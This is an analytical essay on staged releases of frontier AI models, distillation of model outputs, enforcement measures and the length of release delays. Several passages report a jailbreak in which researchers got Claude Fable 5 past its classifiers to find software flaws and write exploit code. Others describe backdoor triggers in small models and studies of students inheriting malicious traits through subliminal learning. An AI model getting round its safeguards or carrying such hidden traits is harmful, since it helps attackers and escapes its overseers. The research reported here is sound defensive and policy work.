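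OpenAI set neither a date nor a condition for publishing the rest. It knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the strategy was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May 2019, when it published the second size of GPT-2. It later published two larger sizes. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three largest models out of 10.

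| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In May, OpenAI said that the factors it had considered before publishing the second size included how easily people could get coherent text from each model, signs of misuse, demand for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. OpenAI concluded that many groups could already train a model like the second one.

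OpenAI also shared the unpublished models privately. By August, four research groups were studying the full GPT-2. Cornell examined whether its text fooled readers, the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas worked on detecting its text. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Middlebury's researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also watched for misuse. It saw people discussing spam and phishing but found no code for doing either and no actual cases, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

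In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of AI-written text would probably have to be right at least 99.9% of the time. In November, it published the full model even though its own detector caught only about 95% of the model's text. One reason OpenAI gave was that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous size's. It also thought that publishing the model would help others build detectors.

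By then, anyone could already download a model the same size as GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, had published their own version in August. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, describes how they rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had shared and adapted the code of another model. The training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test texts, their model predicted the next word about as well as the original. They argued that so many people could do the same that keeping GPT-2 private offered little security.

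More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI had held back their larger models, as OpenAI had, but one group that disagreed was enough to end this restraint. OpenAI still kept to its schedule for about two more months to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Its partners gained more time for research, but the delay did little to keep GPT-2's capabilities from anyone.

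GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to help criminals much, so the lack of misuse is weak evidence about today's models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text improved.

A leak can end a staged release even sooner. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper adds that staged releases have no standard length, and that substantial research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or years.

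### Mythos and Fable in 2026

From 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, who could search for software flaws with up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic set no date for a general release, but it hoped to offer abilities like those of Mythos to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" such safeguards, and that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Seven days later, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards were ready, and Fable 5 went on sale to the public.

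Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. With Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request involves hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like part of a distillation campaign, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

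Anthropic therefore had evidence that it had met its condition. But it had not said beforehand how strong a result it required, and it judged the result itself. Anyone who relied on the 2 June statement would have expected a much longer wait.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern.

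The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. *Staged release*, an online forum post, argues that stages matter most when a developer's own tests are likely to miss something. Anthropic's tests did miss Amazon's method, though Anthropic says the method revealed nothing that only a Mythos-class model could do.

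The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Without a published test that Fable had to pass, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier, the promises or something else ended the ban.

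Anthropic objected that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It has since begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Severity would depend on how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easy it is to discover. The first factor resembles the foreign availability principle in export controls, because a jailbreak matters less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

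Anthropic has withheld the most dangerous skills from the public for almost eight months. In November, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered the newest unrestricted version only to vetted security and life science organisations. During this wait, GLM-5.3 gave everyone one of the withheld skills, the ability to turn Firefox's published fixes into attacks.

Fable's release also shows why a safety condition for selling a model may not be enough for letting others train on it. Fable met Anthropic's condition because of its classifiers, which a model trained on Fable would not inherit.

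Staging also makes it unclear when a release delay should start. A six-month delay would end on 7 October if it started when the first partners got access, and on 9 December if it started with Fable's public release. If the delay is meant to let the developer recover its costs, the public release is the better starting date, perhaps with the 19 days of lost sales added, which would move the end to 28 December. If it is meant to give defenders time before hacking skills spread, neither date works well, because only a few organisations had access in April, and Fable's classifiers also block many requests from ordinary defenders who want to search their own software for flaws.

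### Government testing and GPT-5.6

A week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up voluntary cooperation instead. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so a 90-day wait could have used up much of an American developer's lead.

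The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance for new models. But ten days after signing it, the government used export controls to restrict Fable, so developers had some reason to doubt how voluntary the system would be.

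OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the agencies had finished. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected it might have to stagger the release, but the limits were stricter than it had anticipated. On 26 June, it could offer the model to only around 20 government-approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had started with this small group at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. Officials supported that plan, provided further testing raised no concerns.

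CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. The government approved a wide release by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days after the first customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration. That suggests the testing had some effect, but outsiders still don't know what result would have kept the model back. Open-weight developers had little time to catch up in those 13 days, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only a week after the general release.

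The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use, or when testing would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the government to publish it. According to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), large AI companies had seen it in advance, but most open-source developers had not.

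That secrecy would be a problem for companies that buy training rights in order to publish open-weight student models. They would not know whether their students were capable enough to count as covered models, or whether to plan for another 30 days of testing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the first users, partly so that outside testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. For GPT-5.6, the government both tested the model and approved its first customers.

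### Open-weight models and the Thinking Machines plan

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release another open language model for more than five years. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two days before the closed GPT-5. It approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than its closed models. xAI had released its older models after a delay, whereas OpenAI released a separate, weaker model immediately and kept GPT-5 closed. The gap between OpenAI's two models was therefore in capability, and it had no set end date.

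Thinking Machines, the company behind Inkling, has described how it might move a single model all the way to open weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. It suggests several stages that could come before publication:

- Defenders use the model early, through a hosted service, to find and repair weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build their own tools, while Thinking Machines keeps the weights.
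- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
- The public uses it through a service that watches for misuse.

At each point, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Until it publishes the weights, it can still withdraw access. The stages don't have to come in a fixed order, and a model may never reach the last one, but a model that is too risky today could become safe to publish after defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers for open-weight releases, instead of a simple choice between open and closed.

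In the second stage, customers can adapt the model to a task, which is close to what a buyer of training rights would want. They never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can still stop misuse. The buyer, however, would own a student model trained on the original's outputs.

Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready, but it plans to publish criteria. Until then, the best guide to how it would decide is how it tested Inkling. Its own staff ran tests on hacking, weapons and other harms. Four outside organisations then looked for dangerous behaviour. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to obey harmful requests, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

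The last test, which Thinking Machines credits to earlier work by OpenAI, would suit licensed students well. It measures what a model can do without its safeguards, whereas Fable's tests measured how well the safeguards worked.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, some of which were at least as capable in the dangerous areas. Competitors' releases had in effect already met the condition. The company published Inkling's weights in July but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It has since published the smaller model's weights too.

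### What ended each wait

Three kinds of rule could end a release delay. A fixed rule would end it on a set date, an indexed rule when open-weight models reach a set level, and a conditional rule when the model passes a safety test. None of the staged releases followed any of these rules exactly.

| What the developer held back | Wait | Condition stated beforehand | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
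| The full GPT-2 | Almost 9 months | None | OpenAI's own plan, after others had published an equivalent |
| Stable Diffusion's weights | 12 days | None known | A leak |
| General access to a Mythos-class model | 9 weeks | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse | Anthropic's judgement that it had met the condition |
| Fable 5 during the government's ban | 19 days | None made public | A government decision, after changes by Anthropic |
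| GPT-5.6 for most customers | 13 days | No concerns from further testing | Government approval |
| Mythos's hacking and biology skills | Almost 8 months so far | Secure access for vetted users only | Has not ended for the public |
| Inkling-Small's weights | Not known | Completed testing | The end of testing |

Fable and Inkling-Small come closest to a conditional rule, and GPT-5.6 followed a looser version of one. But in all three cases the public had no measurable standard to check in advance, so the developer or the government could have declared the condition met a month earlier or later. A company that needs several months to plan a student model could not rely on such a promise.

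The cases also differ in what happens if nobody learns anything new. OpenAI said in August 2019 that it would probably publish the full GPT-2 within a few months unless its partners' findings or real misuse changed its mind. Anthropic kept Mythos private until it had good enough safeguards, so the wait could have gone on indefinitely if the work on safeguards had failed.

### Whether precaution keeps open models behind

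Ben Brooks objected to such open-ended waits in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He saw gpt-oss and Meta's decision to delay its largest open model as signs that companies were settling into a permanent practice of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping the best ones closed. He argued that if advanced AI became essential, this would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for technology they could not inspect, adapt or run privately.

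Brooks accepts that open-weight models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But he thinks governments should restrict them only when there is strong evidence of serious harm that cheaper measures can't prevent. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and laboratory suppliers can control dangerous materials. He would allow open models by default but require outside tests and a documented release decision if necessary.

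Later events have weakened part of this argument. In August 2025, Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox a year later are good evidence that some caution about models' hacking skills is justified.

His worry about a permanent gap is harder to answer. Suppose every developer published an open-weight model only if it added no risk beyond existing open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. No developer could then publish the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, even if defenders were ready for it. The limit would move only when some developer broke the rule. Thinking Machines' plan allows better defences to change whether a model can be published, but that will matter only if the company decides how to measure those defences.

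A release delay has a similar effect on student models, which always appear months after their teachers, however good both become. But the delay is a milder restriction than the ones Brooks opposed, since it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a frontier model they trained another way. His objection applies most strongly to a delay that lasts until someone decides the world is ready, and much less to one that ends on a known date unless tests find a specific danger.

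## Enforcing the delay and keeping hazardous skills out

A release delay only holds back companies that would ask for permission, since a developer can use false accounts to train on Claude without waiting. If nobody can stop this, a six-month delay mainly makes law-abiding companies start six months after the others.

Developers may be getting better at stopping unauthorized distillation. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said stronger safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is one person's account, and it doesn't say how many weeks Z.ai lost. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Still, if safeguards can slow an experienced distiller, a delay on training could also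 hold back developers who would ignore the rules.

### How outputs escape

Some developers open accounts under false names. CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. When the American company closes an account in such a network, a new one immediately replaces it.

Others buy access from resellers, who get around country restrictions on American models. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, customers in China can buy Claude tokens for as little as a tenth of the usual price. CNAS found that the largest reseller of Claude had completed over 50,000 sales, and that one reselling company lists account bans as an ordinary business expense. Resellers also pass along everyday coding and translation requests, which hide the ones meant for training.

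Legitimate intermediaries can hide them too. Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' requests, or the answers, with a model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of what people do with Claude there. Routing services, which send each request to whichever model suits it best, can pass requests on under their own name and spread them over several companies.

A developer can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Anyone who runs a service on top of Claude can keep the requests and answers and sell them. The buyer never opens an account with Anthropic, so Anthropic has no account to close. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) writes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but calls these purchases "an elusive vector".

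The last route, which Sequoia described, is for a company to train on a student such as Kimi K2.5 instead of on its teacher. No safeguard on Claude's own service can block this. A release delay wouldn't cover it either unless the rules also forbade training on unlicensed students, and then someone would have to identify those models.

### Recognising distillation

Developers look at what a customer asks, who pays, where the requests come from and how they change over time. Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

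Requests used for distillation often look innocent. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out that every common method of distillation has harmless uses. A teacher may want worked solutions to math problems, and a researcher may want a model to grade another model's answers.

When few accounts are distilling, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 1,000 of which are distilling, and its detector catches 99% of the distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so only 9% of the flagged accounts would be distilling. If the developer closed them all, it would lose about ten honest customers for every distiller it removed. Outsiders can't easily judge real error rates, because the published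 counts cover only the campaigns that developers caught.

Licensed buyers are much easier to watch, since the seller knows who they are. The seller can meter their requests, and the contract can let an auditor compare their training records with what the licence allows. An audit could catch a buyer that started too early or trained on excluded subjects, but it probably wouldn't reveal that an employee had copied the data for someone else.

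Buyers also need some protection. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a legal guide for software developers, suggests that anyone licensing a model from a supplier should require a guarantee that none of its training data came from a breach of another company's terms. But according to the guide, this guarantee offers little protection if the supplier can't pay damages or doesn't know where its own data came from.

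### Making the outputs less useful

Claude's reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, so Anthropic encrypts it. Customers' software receives the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with each new message so Claude can continue where it stopped. But distillers could edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the service now rejects a returned conversation if its earlier parts have changed. On several models, the encrypted reasoning also works only for the account that produced it or a linked one, so banned distillers can't easily move the reasoning they have collected to new accounts.

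The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. It also affects honest developers, whose programs often shorten or edit long conversations. They must either change their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. Claude's answers stay visible, so a student model can still learn from them.

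A developer can also give suspected distillers worse answers. Anthropic does this openly with Fable, telling users when Opus 4.8 has answered instead. The American security agencies' September advisory recommends lowering quality without telling the customer, because a distiller who knew would work around it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes the drawback that honest customers who use a model heavily may now wonder whether they are getting the worse version.

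Anthropic had already run into this problem. Fable launched with another safeguard, against requests that might speed up frontier model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the system card described this safeguard but the launch announcement left it out. Two days after the launch, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong trade-off", according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026).

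Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried a subtler method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. They adjusted the probabilities from which a teacher model picks its words, so that its reasoning remained useful to a reader but was poor training material for student models. Students learned much less mathematics from the altered reasoning than from unaltered reasoning. Stronger alteration also made the teacher less accurate, so the protection would make answers worse for every customer. A developer that sold training rights could give licensed buyers the unaltered text, which would make a licence worth more.

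### Finding out who taught a student

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text. One common kind uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 500 would come from that half. If 560 do, the text is very probably watermarked, since fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary texts would have that many by chance.

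A student model can inherit a watermark from its teacher's answers. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included watermarked answers. When they had access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark even if only 5% of the training text carried it, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. A developer that used a different watermark key for each model could tell whether a student had learned from a model still under the delay or from an older one already open to licensed buyers.

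A determined distiller can probably remove the watermark that a student model inherits. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed it while preserving what the student had learned. A watermark also can't show how the watermarked text reached the student, which may have trained on public web pages that contained it.

Other tests work without a watermark. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 models to identify those made by modifying another model. Of the pairs the test called related, 90% to 95% were, and it found 80% to 90% of all related pairs. But those related models had started from another model's weights, and a student that learned only from a teacher's text has less in common with its teacher. The largest model tested also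 had only 4 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

A reliable test would help in the dispute over Kimi K3. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable to build the model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The September advisory repeats the accusation. The release dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed much to Kimi K3, but they don't rule out a small contribution. A regulator that had to punish early training would face the same uncertainty.

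### What the law protects

Copyright is a poor basis for banning distillation. American copyright requires a human author, so Claude's answers may have no copyright, and developers' terms give customers any rights that do exist. A model's software has a human author, but distillation doesn't copy the software. Patents don't help much either. Sokhansanj notes that learning from a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method, and that the frontier labs haven't claimed it does.

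Contracts are a stronger basis for enforcement, because every customer accepts Anthropic's terms, which forbid training a competing model. But the terms bind only those who accepted them, so they don't cover a company that bought the model's conversations from a reseller or found them online.

The hardest legal argument is about trade secrets, which are valuable information that owners take reasonable steps to keep secret. Competitors are allowed to buy a product and take it apart to work out how it was made, which is called reverse engineering. Sokhansanj doubts that distillation takes a trade secret, because anyone with an account can get the model's ordinary answers. Legal Layer replies that customers who knowingly break the terms lose the right to reverse-engineer, especially if they also used false accounts.

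Both discuss *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website and rebuild the database behind it. Each quote was free, but the courts treated the database as a trade secret, and an appeal court confirmed the competitor's liability in 2024. Legal Layer draws a parallel with millions of requests to Claude, but concedes that a model's abilities are not a database and that no court has tested the comparison.

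The argument looks stronger for reasoning traces than for answers. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic has since reported that Alibaba took reasoning traces from two Opus models, and has explained how users could get past the encryption. A developer that later sold such traces would have to require buyers to keep them confidential or risk losing the protection.

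The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers some of the methods. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, so breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate it. Sokhansanj thinks the law could still apply to someone who returns under a false identity after a company has blocked them. The offense would then be the unauthorized access, regardless of what the person did with the answers.

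### Bills and sanctions

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 15 April 2026. A House committee approved it by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the Secretary of State to assess which foreign groups extract abilities from closed American models, and would create a public list of them. The government could then impose financial sanctions on these groups or put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing law is probably too weak but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

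The Entity List may be a weak punishment. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't count answers from an AI service as controlled exports, so an American company might still be allowed to serve a listed customer. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, for other reasons, and has kept releasing strong models. CNAS therefore wants an emergency order that would ban American companies from providing AI services to named distillers.

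The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. In an April memorandum, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. The security agencies issued their advisory in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. China dismissed the American claims (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026) and has threatened countermeasures if Washington restricts Chinese models.

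A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act from October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define how an attack differs from the ordinary sharing among open models.

These measures target foreign companies. An American company that trained on Claude a month before the delay ended would mainly risk a lawsuit from Anthropic or the loss of its account.

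### Agreeing on a common delay

A long delay protects little if competitors sell training rights to similar models sooner, so developers might want to agree on a shared delay, but antitrust law makes that risky. When competitors agree to withhold a product, courts may treat the agreement as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* raises this problem for a plan in which all developers would first release new models only to trusted partners. An agreement to sell no training rights for six months looks much the same. Courts sometimes do weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but even then they have tended to reject public safety arguments.

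This fear already limits cooperation against leakage. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Privacy law adds to the uncertainty because it restricts what a company may reveal about its customers' messages.

In July, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or distillation by China. It would also let them coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model if they notified the Justice Department first. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' organisation advised the bill's sponsors.

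The protection would cover only companies that could prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed dangers, so it would not cover a delay meant partly to protect revenue. It is also unclear whether postponing training rights would count as delaying a release, since the model would already be on sale.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the delay in law. Sequoia's idea of making training rights a condition of large federal contracts might also work, because the government rather than the sellers would choose the terms. Otherwise, each developer would have to choose a delay alone and accept that a competitor might sell sooner.

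### Whether a licence can leave out dangerous skills

A licence could allow others to train on the model's coding answers early but make them wait longer for hacking and biology. The seller would refuse requests on the excluded subjects or delete those answers from the data. This works only if a student model can't learn the excluded skills from the remaining answers.

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained without the filtering, or about five sixths. The simpler explanation is that hacking is largely ordinary programming, though some relevant material may also have escaped the filter. Someone who can read a large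 program and work out why it fails has much of the skill needed to find a security flaw in it. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum warns that distilling advanced coding skills could raise the risk of cyberattacks.

Biology may be easier to separate, because it depends more on specific facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects and resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. The experiment filtered all of the models' original training data, whereas a seller of training rights controls only its own model's answers. The buyer's base model may already know a good deal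 of biology.

A student model could also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this *subliminal learning* in a paper of that title. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a more worrying test, the teacher model had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

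Cloud and colleagues also proved why this happens when the changes are small. The teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's training moves its parameters slightly in some direction, d. J describes how small changes in the parameters affect the outputs on the training questions, whatever their subject. With a squared-error penalty, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is d·JᵀJd = |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves slightly towards it.

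The proof assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, and in the experiments the trait usually failed to pass between different base models. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and found it fragile. It came mostly from a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

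Buyers of training rights would normally use their own base model, so subliminal learning is probably a small risk for them. The risk isn't zero, since OLMo-3-32B came to name OpenAI or Anthropic as its maker after training on their models' answers. Those answers may have contained ordinary clues, though. The risk would be greater if a developer sold rights to a teacher built on an open-weight model, because the buyer could start from the same weights. In all these experiments with language models, the student picked up a preference or an attitude, which is very different from the ability to attack a network.

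The overlap between coding and hacking is the bigger obstacle, because a licence that only excludes questions about hacking would give limited protection. The seller would also need to test the finished student model without its safeguards, as Thinking Machines tested Inkling. A buyer could then use a coding student privately at once, but publish its weights only if it had no dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open-weight models.

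### Teachers that retire before the delay ends

AI companies stop offering old models to free computing power for new ones, so a model may be withdrawn before others are allowed to train on it. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it in July, less than five months later. Anthropic scheduled Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be retired on 19 February 2026, five days short of a year after its release. Under a 12-month delay, buyers could not have trained on either model.

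Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which means it could bring a retired teacher back for licensed buyers if someone paid for the chips to run it. It would be cheaper for the developer to save a large collection of the teacher's answers before retiring it and sell them when the delay ends. Buyers could train a student to imitate the saved answers, but the teacher could no longer grade the student's own attempts.

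## Working out the length of the delay

Most proposals for sharing frontier models after a wait don't say how long the wait should be. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one to three months. Within that time, any lab that releases a frontier model would have to publish the weights of a small "analog model" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The lab would train the analog on the same data as the large model and distil it from that model.

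The purpose is safety research. Outsiders could find a way to correct a fault in the analog, and the lab could then apply the correction to the large model. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Researchers found an adjustment to its internal activity that switched the behaviour off, and converted the adjustment for two larger models. The trigger then worked less than 5% of the time, down from about 100%. But the larger models had only 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models.

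The paper proposes waiting one to three months because the lab needs time to add safeguards and look for dangerous behaviour, and outside researchers need the analog while the large model is still new. These reasons are sensible, but they would support a wait of two weeks or five months nearly as well. The paper relies on the size limit to stop the analog from taking the lab's customers, but this may not work. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its 32-billion-parameter student would just fit under a 5% limit, yet that student came close to R1's scores on three tests.

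In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose that companies using antitrust protection like that in the bill Just Security discussed should have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models in return. The companies would release these versions on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

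A release schedule is useful because it lets other developers plan. They can't plan around the next open-weight model from American companies, which publish these models voluntarily and irregularly. A startup that knows a model will arrive in March can prepare its data and hire people, even if it would have preferred to get it in January.

The trade works only if the government will grant the protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The administration's reply suggests it sees the exemption as a way to keep competitors out. A narrower exemption for sharing security information might have a better chance, but it would be worth less to the companies, which might then refuse to publish anything in return.

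Both proposals release weights rather than training rights. A published model can be used immediately, but a buyer of training rights still has to train a student model. To compare the two waits, we therefore have to add the student's training time to the wait for training rights.

### Three conditions

Let T be the release delay, g the catch-up lag, s the time a buyer needs to make a student, and a the adaptation time defenders need. All are in months, and for now T, g and a are measured from the day the teacher goes on sale. Suppose also that the student matches its teacher and that the buyer publishes the student's weights.

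- The closed teacher is still better than every open-weight model when training rights begin only if T < g.
- The student gives the public something new only if it appears before another open-weight model of the same ability, so T + s < g.
- Defenders have enough time before the student appears only if T + s ≥ a.

If the student appears first, it leads the other open-weight model by g − (T + s) months. Users of open-weight models gain those months at the expense of defenders, and no choice of T can give the same month to both groups.

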